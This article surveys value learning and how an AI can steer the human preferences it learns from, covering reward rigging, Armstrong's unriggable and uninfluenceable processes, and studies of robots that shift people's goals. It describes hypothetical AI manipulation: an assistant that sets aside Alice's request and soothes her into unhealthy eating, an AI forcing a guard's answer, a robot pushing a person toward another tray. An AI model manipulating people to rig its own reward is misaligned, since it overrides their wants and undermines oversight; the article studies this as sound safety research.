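# Defining an AI's influence on the learning of the human it learns from

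## Value learning, and why the AI's influence on the human matters

Value learning is the practice of inferring what a human wants from their behaviour, answers or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each course of events according to how good it is. Most methods treat what the human wants as a fixed fact to be measured. But people change their minds, partly under the influence of AI systems that advise them, entertain them or ask them questions, so an AI can alter the wants it is trying to learn. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to define that influence precisely enough to limit it.

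### From written rewards to learned ones

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and in its classical form the designer supplies the reward function. This is easy for a game, where winning and losing already come with a score, but hard for a language model, because the behaviour people want from it does not fit into a simple numerical formula (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop that designers tend to fall into when they write a formula anyway. They write a proxy that seems to match their goal, the system finds some easy behaviour that scores well on the proxy without achieving the goal, they add a requirement, and the loop starts again.

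The usual solution for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well on the reward model, while keeping it close to a reference copy.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys many sources of evidence besides comparisons. A person can demonstrate a task, and the AI can infer a reward function that would explain the demonstration (inverse reinforcement learning). A person can also give instructions in words, push a robot's arm onto a better path, or switch the robot off. Even a pair of shoes lined up at the front door is evidence, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

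Their proposal is to read every one of these as a choice. The person picks an option c out of some set, and the probability of picking it grows exponentially with its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r is a candidate reward function, the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have picked, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The AI starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each candidate before seeing any evidence. After observing a choice, it multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it and considers two candidates that start out equally probable. One gives the path round the rug a point more than the path across it, and the other gives it a point less. With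 β = 1, if the person chooses the path round the rug once, the probability of the first candidate rises from 50% to 73%. A second such choice raises it to 88%.

How much a person's choice reveals depends on the alternatives. On a small grid with a rug and a goal, Jeon and colleagues let a person compare two paths that both reach the goal. If the person prefers the path that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out every reward function that rewards walking on the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration reveals more because the person could have taken any path, so the robot can also rule out the reward functions that penalize reaching the goal. With enough questions, however, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, because a demonstration gives information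 only about paths from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two paths.

These methods differ a good deal, but they all treat the human as having one reward function that stays fixed while the AI learns it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) makes this explicit for demonstrations, which it generally assumes to be optimal for the human's "internal" reward function.

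### The AI's learning and the human's learning

Armstrong and colleagues use a toy case that illustrates the remaining terms. A child, who stands in for the AI, asks one parent for career advice and is told either "banker" or "doctor". A history is a record of what the child did and then observed. There are four possible histories, since the child can ask either parent and get either answer. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Here the child can ask the mother, ask the father, or toss a coin to choose between them. The prior gives the probability of each way the parents might answer. They could both say "banker", both say "doctor", or disagree in either of two ways. Of the two candidate reward functions, the banker's gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, on the assumption that a banker's rewards are easier to get.

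The child also needs a reward-learning process, which is a rule for turning a history into probabilities over reward functions. This child's rule is crude, because it adopts with certainty whatever the parent says. If the child knows in advance that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", then asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to a reward of 1. A child trying to maximise its final reward therefore asks the mother. It has picked its own answer by choosing whom to ask, even though neither parent has changed their mind.

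The human's learning is a separate process, in which a person's beliefs, preferences and values change with experience, whether or not an AI is steering them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who is still finding out what they like and tries several genres before settling on thrillers. A predictor watches the choices and estimates the viewer's reward function. For one model of the viewer, the paper proves a bound on the predictor's error that has two parts. The first is the gap between the predictor's estimate and what the viewer currently believes they enjoy, which the reward-learning process has to close. The second is the gap between that belief and what the viewer would in fact enjoy, which only the viewer's own learning can close.

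The predictor in this model only watches, so it cannot influence what the viewer learns. A real recommender, however, chooses which films to show. A viewer who never sees a thriller may never learn that they like thrillers, and the recommender's record will then show no taste for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open the case of a predictor that can act.

Their viewer has a fixed true reward function, and only the viewer's knowledge of it changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that restriction in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for the human's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how the person evaluates events at a given time, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

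### How learning turns into steering

Problems arise when the AI acts while it is still learning. A developer could separate the two by collecting human judgements first and optimising afterwards. Running them together has the advantage that a human can correct the reward function as the system discovers exploits. But the human's later feedback then depends on what the AI does today, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, which makes that feedback another outcome the AI can optimise.

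Their formula for the value of a policy π makes the consequence visible:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R(h)

The outer sum runs over histories h and the inner one over reward functions R. The policy affects which history comes about, and that history is both what R scores and the evidence that determines which R is used to score it. The AI can therefore raise V either by bringing about events that score better under a given reward function, or by bringing about evidence that favours a reward function under which high scores are easy to get. The second method raises V whenever some values are easier to satisfy than others, as being a banker is in the toy case.

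An AI can have an incentive to influence the human without malice, and without even representing the human as someone to be fooled. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user types it correctly, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender trained on long-run engagement has the way users' preferences shift as part of its environment, and training that rewards good use of the environment will reward good use of that part too.

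The argument holds only if the AI can affect the evidence or the person, the candidate values differ in how easily the AI can satisfy them, and the AI gains more from steering than it loses. The argument also concerns the best policy under an objective, which a trained system may not find. A formal test can determine whether a particular learning process leaves room for steering, but experiments are needed to find out whether deployed systems do steer.

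### Alice

Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which an AI can steer what it learns by influencing the human. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, even before it has done anything to change her.

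In the example, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits. Its best policy is therefore to ignore her first request and support a routine of unhealthy eating, which leaves Alice sincerely satisfied.

This is worse than the case of the child with two parents, because the reward-learning process has made no mistake. The child's problem came from a bad rule for collecting evidence, and a better rule, such as counting only the mother's answer, would fix it. But the assistant is right that Alice now wants the fast food, and a more accurate estimate of her present wants would only confirm it. If anything went wrong, it was the change in Alice's wants, and she might have been horrified at the start to see where she was heading.

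The "if" is needed because the same soothing, with the same effect on her satisfaction, would look like decent care if her fears about food had been groundless and were making her miserable. Carroll and colleagues make this point about another of their examples, in which the same mathematics can describe objectionable influence or influence one might welcome, depending on the story attached to it. Alice's case is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often real assistants do this. It does show that a developer cannot tell from high satisfaction at the end whether the assistant served Alice's wants or replaced them, because the assistant helps produce the signal used to judge it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise the same objection to any definition of alignment that rests only on satisfying the preferences people express.

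### Why forbidding all influence fails

Kanwal and Tran call it "an implausible goal" to forbid the AI to change the human at all, and the psychology they collect mostly supports them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. They express different preferences over the same options depending on whether an experimenter asks them to choose, rate or set a price, and the order of questions in a survey shifts their answers. After choosing, people also tend to value the option they took more and the one they rejected less, most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand, which is when a value learner has most reason to ask. Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems, because a framing effect shows that an answer depends on the question but doesn't show whether anything lasting in the person changed.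 Still, a ban on all influence would have to cover temporary effects too, and then the AI could hardly ask anything.

People also want some of the influence. A tutor fails if pupils' beliefs never change, and Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. They analyze a strict ban on influence, which requires the human's evaluations to develop just as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this ban is to do nothing. Leaving influence out of the model doesn't help either, because the influence continues and nobody can see it. They compare this to trying to make a decision system fair by hiding race or sex from it.

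People also disagree about what the proposed ban would protect. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *uninfluenceable agents* imagines an optimist and a pessimist about value learning. The optimist holds that a person's true values are already settled when the AI starts, so any sensible learning process should depend only on them. The pessimist replies that people construct their terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, after that point. On the optimist's view, the AI's influence is a kind of measurement error, while on the pessimist's view, the AI will be present as the values form, so there are no earlier values to protect from it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, comes closer to the pessimist's view. It defines value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents,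 and allows that the agents' actions may shape how human values develop.

Whichever camp is right, a developer who wants to limit an AI's influence has to be able to say how much influence it had and, as Carroll and colleagues ask, "relative to what?" Influence is the difference that the AI's policy makes, either to the human's cognitive state or to what the AI learns, so measuring it requires a baseline, often the policy of doing nothing. Experiments on people can make the same kind of comparison. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which some participants gave up Facebook. Those participants followed the news less and became less polarised than those who kept it, and the gap measures Facebook's influence relative to not using it.

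A baseline clearly distinguishes the two toy cases. The child who asks the mother changes what it learns but does not change either parent. The assistant's influence on what Alice eats depends on what she would have done without it. That influence was large if she would have kept to her diet, but small if she would have gone back to fast food within a month anyway, however poor the assistant's advice. Whether a large influence was also illegitimate is a separate judgement, and its criteria are disputed. But a rule that caps or penalises influence needs a baseline first, because the amount of influence is undefined without one.

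## Choosing a model of a human who is still learning

To compare an AI's effect with a baseline, a developer has to predict how the person would change in either case, which takes a model of how people learn. In its general form, such a model is an update rule:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, eₜ)

Here θₜ is the person's cognitive state at time t, eₜ is what they experience at that time, and f is the rule by which the experience changes that state. The rule can leave out earlier experiences as long as θ includes whatever the person remembers of them. The AI observes θ only through reports, such as answers, clicks and choices, which also depend on the question or menu in front of the person.

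An AI can act at four places in this scheme, which is a way to organise the problem, not an established taxonomy. It can choose the experience, as a recommender does when it decides which films to show. It can act on the current state without teaching the person anything, for instance by delaying someone's dinner until they are hungry and then asking what they would like. Hunger reliably changes how impatient people are and how they weigh risks, according to research that Kanwal and Tran cite. It can change the rule f, so that the person later learns differently from the same experience, as a tutor does by training pupils to check their sources or a feed does by shortening its users' attention span. Or it can change only the report. For example, a website that hides the "no" button gets more people to agree, though their wishes may not change.

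The boundaries between experience, state, rule and report are partly a matter of convention. Answering a question can change the person, so a question is also an experience, and if we count habits of learning as part of θ, we can treat a change to f as a change of state. But acting on the report alone changes only the evidence that reaches the reward-learning process, while acting on any of the other three changes the person. Models of the human differ mainly in which parts of θ they allow to change.

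### Values the human already knows

The simplest assumption is that a person has fixed values and knows what they are. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) assumes this. It describes a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function, which only the human knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped devise CIRL, described the wider family of "assistance games" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as games in which the person knows the goal and the system has to learn it by interacting with them.

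This gives the AI a definite target and, because it is uncertain about that target, a reason to watch and ask. It also makes learning easy. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) consider a person who chooses repeatedly from the same options and picks the best one more often than any other. They prove that a robot that copies the person's most frequent choice makes a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the task continues. Nobody who has to discover the best option from scratch can do as well in general, because their expected losses grow at least as fast as the logarithm of time.

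Assuming that a person's preferences are settled is reasonable when they want a coffee, but less so when they are arranging a new desk and may try several layouts before finding one that works. If a robot treats each attempt as a settled preference, it will infer the wrong ones. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) make the same criticism of standard inverse reinforcement learning, which tends to assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time.

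### Values the human is still discovering

In the main model of Chan and colleagues, the human's values are fixed, but the human has to learn them from experience. The model is based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of trial-and-error learning named after slot machines. A player chooses among several "arms", each with an average reward the player does not know. In each round of the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the human sees the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions and the pulls. In terms of the update rule, the robot acts on the human's experience, so it can change what the human believes about the arms but not how much the human would enjoy them.

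A robot that assumes a person already knows what they want can keep them from ever learning it. Suppose the human always suggests the arm with the best average so far, and the robot pulls whichever arm the human has suggested most often. One unlucky result can put the human off the better arm. The robot then keeps pulling the other arm, so the human never gets the experience that would correct the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can stay stuck like this forever. A robot can avoid this by occasionally pulling every arm, less and less often over time, and otherwise following the human's most frequent suggestion. The average loss per round then shrinks to zero, provided that the human suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm.

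They also trained robots to help simulated humans with a four-armed bandit over 50 rounds, where each pull gave a reward of one or zero. The table gives the change in total reward compared with leaving the human alone.

| How the simulated human chooses | Robot has the right model of the human | Robot assumes the human already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
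| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might plausibly pay well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong assumption, the robot did worse than no robot in every case but one. The near-optimal human lost a little even with the right model, because the robot's training was approximate and there was hardly anything to improve. Assuming some kind of learning wasn't always enough, since the human in the top row lost reward when the robot assumed any of the other four ways of learning.

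A poor learner gained the most from the robot's help. A human who switches arms after every loss never settles on one, because even the best arm sometimes loses. But the robot can infer exactly what the last reward was from the switching, so it can do the learning for both of them. Across the strategies that Chan and colleagues tested, the more the human's first five suggestions revealed about the best arm, the less reward the pair lost (a correlation of −0.82). How much a robot can help a person therefore depends on how much the person reveals as well as on how well they learn.

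In another version, the robot could either pull an arm itself or let the human pull one. The trained robots first pulled the arms evenly to show the human what each was like, then watched the human choose, and finally pulled the arm they judged best. Robots trained to assume that the human already knew the answer skipped the first phase. Here the best policy is to influence the human's learning deliberately, which is harmless only because the model fixes in advance what the human would enjoy. Exposure to the arms can therefore correct the human's beliefs without any risk of creating new tastes.

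Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all these humans were short programs. Nothing in the humans' surroundings carried over from one round to the next. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, a 2021 follow-up, adds humans who avoid risk, but it too describes itself as a stepping stone to more complex models.

### Fitting the update rule to people

Chan and colleagues gave each robot a strategy to assume the person was following. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, instead estimate f from records of people learning to control a robot. They can't observe what a person believes, so they assume that people act nearly optimally given their current beliefs and goals. They train a neural network to predict how those beliefs and goals change over time by maximizing the probability of the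 actions that people took. To make the calculation feasible, they approximate the physics as linear and the person's reward as quadratic.

The estimated rule then becomes part of the robot's planning problem. The state of the world includes the person's internal model (their current beliefs about the robot, their goal or their preferences), and the robot can predict how its movements will change that model. If changing the person leads to more reward for the robot, the best plan will change them.

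In one simulation, this happens even though the robot is never instructed to influence anyone. A simulated person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays, without noticing that only one has room. The robot is rewarded for getting the object into that tray with little effort and without overriding the person much. The reward does not depend on what the person wants. The robot still pushes hard at the start, which shifts the person's goal to the tray with room, and it can then help less. A comparison robot that assumes people never learn pushes too weakly to change the person's mind, and eventually just carries out the person's commands.

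However, the result depends on how the simulated people learn. They treat the arm's movement, which the robot half controls, as evidence about what they want. The simulation therefore shows that a planner will exploit this learning rule, but it does not show that real people learn this way.

The experiment with real people tested something more modest. Twelve participants supplied the data for estimating f, and ten others took part in a comparison of working with and without teaching. They pointed a finger at a webcam to guide a robot arm around four targets in a diamond pattern, while software made the arm drift along one axis or the other. Each participant worked with one drifting arm unaided and with another that altered their commands to teach them, making three attempts of about a minute each. Tian and colleagues found that people's commands were closer to the best possible ones with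 teaching, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first, which apparently helped people notice and correct for it.

The participants did not report the improvement. In a survey, Tian and colleagues found no significant difference in how easy people thought the arm was to control (p = 0.689) or how well they thought they understood it (p = 0.299). They suspect that the sessions were too short for anyone to notice. With only ten people, the survey can't show that the teaching went unnoticed, but it gives a developer little reason to rely on people's own accounts to detect influence. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and they learned a physical fact about a robot, so the study provides no evidence that the method can change a real person's goals.

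Tian and colleagues also warn that if people have a bias the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the neural network will adjust the estimated rule to compensate. The robot may then influence people in ways nobody intended.

### Changed beliefs that look like changed values

The person with the three trays may not have changed what they wanted. Tian and colleagues say that one could also describe the person's reward as constant and only the subgoal as changing, but that robots will often fail to represent the difference.

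*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains how a common method of reward learning loses the distinction between means and ends. Suppose someone chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, a helpful assistant should cook them more often. But if she prefers the taste of ice cream and eats vegetables for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. She makes the same choice in both cases, although vegetables are an end in the first and a means in the second.

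The reward of a state is how good it is in itself, and its value also includes what is likely to follow. A person comparing two short sequences of events will normally consider where each one leads. The usual method of learning from these comparisons assumes that only the rewards within the sequences matter. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the comparisons are between single steps from the same starting point, and there are enough of them to link all the states, the method learns the value function instead of the reward function. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of the two.

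Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. Their example has a neutral state, an unpleasant intermediate state where the agent loses one point, and a final state with a large reward. The agent can reach the final state only through the intermediate one, and must then spend a long time in the neutral state before it can try again. If the learned reward function gives the intermediate state even a little credit for what it leads to, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever, which is the worst policy under the person's true reward function.

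Their model person has accurate expectations about the future. Once beliefs can be wrong, or can change, the same confusion matters for influence. Suppose the woman in the example assigns −1 to the taste of vegetables and 3 to their expected health benefit, for a total of 2, and assigns 1 to ice cream. With the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues and β = 1, she picks vegetables 73% of the time. If she then comes to believe that the health benefit is only 1, the total for vegetables falls to 0 and she picks them 27% of the time. A learner that attributes every choice to reward will wrongly conclude that she likes vegetables less, even though her dislike of the taste and her concern for her health haven't changed.

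An AI can therefore change the learned reward function by changing a human's belief, and the change looks the same whether the AI told the human the truth or a lie. A rule that limits shifts in apparent preferences would also restrict honest information, unless the AI can distinguish means from ends. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help it do so. In a discussion of inverse reinforcement learning, a commenter writing as jessicata points out that people might like apples, or might act as if they did through some irrationality, and that an observer couldn't tell which from any amount of behaviour.

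### Whether fixed values remove the motive to manipulate

That discussion followed a post by Stuart Armstrong, who thinks that models with fixed values offer less protection than they seem to. In an earlier paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) had already argued that an agent which follows its current values while learning new ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. In the post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argues that CIRL has a related problem, because its model of the human is so incomplete that the AI can push its learning towards whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy.

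Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments, and in reply Armstrong gave the example of a robot that has to deliver something to a person's home or office. He writes its reward as

w = Iᵤ·u + Iᵥ·v

where u is the reward for home delivery and v is the reward for office delivery. One of the two indicators, Iᵤ and Iᵥ, equals 1 and the other equals 0. Going to the office takes more energy, and the robot loses reward for using energy. If the designers define Iᵤ as 1 when "the human says home delivery, if asked", the robot will make the human say so if it can.

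Christiano thought this a strange way to build the robot. A more natural model treats the answer as evidence of a preference the human had before the robot acted. A Bayesian learner, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, cannot expect to move them in a chosen direction on average. If the robot knows it will force the answer "home", it learns nothing from hearing "home". If it doesn't know it can affect the answer, it has no reason to try. Christiano could find no case between the two, and wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior".

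The commenter jessicata gave a numerical example. An AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, and it assumes that people report their liking correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have just taken the drug. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, so giving it has an expected value of −1. If the person says they like it, the AI's probability rises to 73%, and if they say they don't, it falls to 14%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely the AI thinks each answer is, is the original 40%. The AI would learn just as much by asking without giving heroin, so it gives none.

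But the AI in this example behaves well partly because it predicts, incorrectly according to jessicata, that a person who has been given heroin will probably still say they dislike it. Armstrong responded by imagining an AI that predicts the addiction correctly but interprets all behaviour as rational. That AI could conclude that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. Christiano and jessicata replied that it would be odd to use one model to predict people and a separate one to interpret them, and jessicata knew of nobody who had advocated the version she took Armstrong to mean.

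Armstrong's broader reply is harder to dismiss. He accepts that the Bayesian guarantee holds if the AI's actions cannot affect the values it is learning about, but says that most proposals for value learning break this condition. Christiano doubts that anyone will manage to specify a good enough model of how behaviour depends on preferences. These doubts are compatible with the guarantee, because its conditions can be sufficient even if designers seldom meet them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback breaks Armstrong's condition if developers keep collecting comparisons while the system is in use, because the system's target then includes answers it has helped to shape.

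Armstrong also notes that keeping the average fixed is not enough. A robot that makes the human answer at random leaves the expected probability of "home" unchanged, but the answer no longer depends on what the human wants. Researchers therefore distinguish an unriggable process, in which the AI can't push the expected result in a chosen direction, from an uninfluenceable one. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* informally describes an uninfluenceable process as one that only learns objective facts about the universe.

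### Values that do not exist yet

Christiano's argument works only if the preference exists before the AI acts. In the thread under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, the commenter who imagined the optimist and the pessimist about value learning thinks this holds only for some values. Narrow values concern things like having a nice time now or staying in control of one's AI systems, and many of them plausibly exist from the start. Ambitious values concern how the universe should go in the long run. On this view, people form coherent ambitious values only by reflecting, so those values cannot have caused their earlier behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning explains behaviour as the result of values, so it would get ambitious values wrong.

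Another commenter replies that the values do exist at the start, because they are implicit in the algorithm the brain runs. The commenter asks why anyone should care how a long process of reflection turned out if their values appeared only at the end of it. The thread's answer is that caring about one's own reflection is a narrow value, which a person can already have. The update rule suggests another problem with the claim that the values exist at the start, because even if θ₀ and f are settled, where a person ends up also depends on their experiences along the way, and an AI may supply many of those.

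Psychology gives some support to the idea of constructed values, though how much depends on the kind of value. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Momentary wants are the least stable. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to the smaller one when it comes within reach, without having learned anything new. Priorities also shift toward emotionally meaningful relationships as people age. Abstract values such as security and benevolence last longer and recur across cultures, but they are too general to determine what someone will choose. Someone can value benevolence all their life and still have no view on how large the future population should be until they think about it.

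Much of this evidence also fits the model in which people discover fixed values. A person who comes to love an activity by doing it may have acquired a new taste or found one that was there all along. Their choices could be the same in either case, so an AI designer can't settle the matter by collecting more of them. The discovery model has the advantage of a standard for good influence, which is that it brings a person's beliefs about what they would enjoy closer to the truth. If values are constructed, there is no such standard, and the designer has to decide which of the person's successive evaluations should count. The DR-MDP objectives of Carroll and colleagues make that decision explicit.

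A designer could avoid the problem by learning only narrow values. An anonymous commenter on Armstrong's post, who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, thought the method was only meant to do this, and that AI assistants would then help people with everything else, including moral reflection. The commenter under *Uninfluenceable learning agents* objects that nobody has a good account of how an AI smarter than its overseers should pursue their short-term aims when those aims look incoherent to it. Learning ambitious values instead would require a process of reflection that people trust, and anyone who had one could use it to choose the AI's actions directly.

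Christiano reports, though he says he may have misunderstood, that the computer scientist Stuart Russell favours a middle course, in which the AI would learn people's preferences about how to deliberate and then carry out the deliberation. Wei Dai, another commenter on Armstrong's post, is less hopeful. He expects AI to help first with activities that people understand well enough to describe mathematically, and with moral philosophy among the last. Until then, the AI would be learning from people who don't know what their values are or how to find out, or who wrongly think they know, which he suspects may be true of most people.

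## Testing whether the AI can steer what it learns

A developer can test whether an AI can steer its own learning without settling what the human's values are, or whether they exist yet. The test needs only the reward-learning process and the AI's beliefs about what it might observe. Armstrong and colleagues exactly define two properties such a process can have. It is unriggable if the AI cannot shift its expected result, and uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that the AI cannot change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, so the AI could still manipulate it in some odd ways.

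### Why updating on evidence is not enough

An AI can start with a prior and update it on evidence without learning anything. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, gives an example. Someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. An observer wants to predict whether it will show heads in two hours, and can visit it for a few minutes after the first hour. A sensible observer starts at 50% and then predicts whichever side the coin showed at the end of the visit. If the observer can also turn the coin over, the same prior and update rule still give a correct prediction, but the observer now chooses the answer.

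In *Reward function learning: the value function* (2018), Armstrong compares this to the difference between a read-only list and a writable one. An AI that looks up what is right on a read-only list cannot affect the answer, but an AI that uses a writable list or asks its programmer often can. He warns that designers easily overlook the switch from one to the other, and that a more powerful AI may find a way to write on a list its designers thought was read-only.

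*Learning and manipulating learning* also describes an AI that wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Suppose its rule is to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, to ask that guard and adopt the answer. The AI can exploit this rule, even though it sounds like careful inquiry. If death is much easier to bring about than cake, and the AI is almost sure that the truthful guard would say "cake", it does best by never asking. It could also take control of the guard and force the answer "death".

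A cruder rule makes the AI immediately ask one guard at random and adopt the answer. The AI cannot steer the result, but it may well adopt a liar's answer, so a process can be impossible to steer and still give the wrong answer. The AI does learn something true, though. If the guard says "cake", then either the guard is truthful and humans prefer cake, or the guard is lying and humans prefer death.

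An AI cannot observe a person's preferences directly. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) points out that the AI needs "bridging assumptions" about how to update its view of those preferences when the person does something, such as ordering Sichuan hot pot in a restaurant. These assumptions are part of the reward-learning process, and a developer can examine whether they allow the AI to steer what it learns before asking whether they are correct.

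### The definitions

Armstrong and colleagues let the AI take n actions and make one observation after each. A complete history hₙ records all of them, and a partial history hₘ records only the first m. An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history so far and the AI's next action. The AI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has a prior over the possibilities. A reward-learning process is any rule that supplies

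P(R | hₙ)

which is the probability of each reward function R after each complete history. This is deliberately broad. An AI that writes down its own reward function and then reads it back also has a reward-learning process in this sense.

The definition uses the complete history because an AI that scores each action by its current estimate of the reward function can behave strangely. Armstrong's 2018 post gives the example of a household robot that can push two levers, one of which makes cooking its task and the other washing. Cooking two pizzas gives 1 under the cooking function, cleaning up a mud splatter gives 0.5 under the washing function, and each move subtracts 0.05 under both. If the robot scores each action by whichever function is current, one of its best plans is to push the cooking lever, cook the pizzas, push the washing lever and clean up the mud, for a total of 1.05. This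 is more than it could get under either function alone. Scoring the whole history by the final reward function prevents this switching.

To compare policies, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions the AI might end up with, weighting each by its probability:

e(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ) · R

This average is itself a reward function. If the AI gives two reward functions a probability of 50% each, e scores every history halfway between the scores that the two functions give it. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history hₘ, the expected final average

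Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π) · e(hₙ)

is the same for every policy π. The sum runs over complete histories. If the expected average depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

For an unriggable process, this expected average can serve as the AI's estimate before the history is complete, written e(hₘ). The property then has a step-by-step form. For every action a the AI could take next,

e(hₘ) = Σ P(o | hₘ, a) · e(hₘao)

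where the sum runs over the observations o that might follow. The AI's present estimate equals the average of the estimates it might have one step later, whatever it does in that step. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example, because each bet can change the amount but no choice of bets changes the expected amount. The same principle also goes by the name "conservation of expected evidence": if someone expects new evidence to make them more confident on average, they should be more confident already.

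An AI that can't steer what it learns can still learn. Suppose a coin that has already landed decides which of two reward functions is correct. If the AI looks, it has a 50% chance of becoming certain of each one. If it doesn't look, it stays at 50% for each. The expected probabilities are the same either way, so looking only removes the uncertainty. But if the AI can also set the coin to heads, the process is riggable, because what the AI expects to learn depends on what it decides to do.

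The definition of uninfluenceable is about where the reward function comes from. A process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ), which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

P(R | hₙ) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | hₙ)

with the sum running over environments. The second factor is the AI's ordinary belief about which environment it is in. The AI's actions can affect how much it finds out about the environment, but they can't affect which reward function goes with which environment.

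Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable. If we average the formula over all the histories a policy might produce, the fixed rule stays the same and only the beliefs about the environment vary. A Bayesian learner's beliefs about the environment don't change on average, as Christiano argued in his exchange with Armstrong. The average is therefore Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | hₘ), which doesn't depend on the policy.

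### The same child under three priors

The child who asks one parent for career advice always adopts that parent's answer. This rule can produce any of these kinds of process, depending only on what the child believes about the parents. BD is the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and BB, DB and DD follow the same pattern.

| What the child believes | Chance of learning "banker" from the mother | Chance of learning "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
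|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD each have probability 1/2 | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four environments have probability 1/4 | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD is certain | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the top row, the parents always agree. The fixed rule assigns the banker's reward function to BB and the doctor's to DD, so the child can find out which of the two environments is real by asking either parent. The bottom row is the familiar case in which the child already knows both answers and so chooses its own reward function.

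The child cannot shift the odds in the middle row either, because "banker" has a probability of 50% from both parents. But there is no fixed rule that would make the process uninfluenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose there were such a rule. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the child is certain that the banker's reward function is correct. The rule must therefore give

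½ · P(banker | BB) + ½ · P(banker | BD) = 1

No probability can exceed 1, so both of these must equal 1, and the banker's function must be certain in BD. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely, and by the same reasoning the doctor's function must be certain in BD. The two functions can't both be certain in the same environment, so the rule doesn't exist.

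For any prior, the chance of learning "banker" is P(BB) + P(BD) if the child asks the mother and P(BB) + P(DB) if it asks the father. The process is therefore unriggable exactly when P(BD) = P(DB). By the argument above, it is uninfluenceable only when both of these probabilities are zero.

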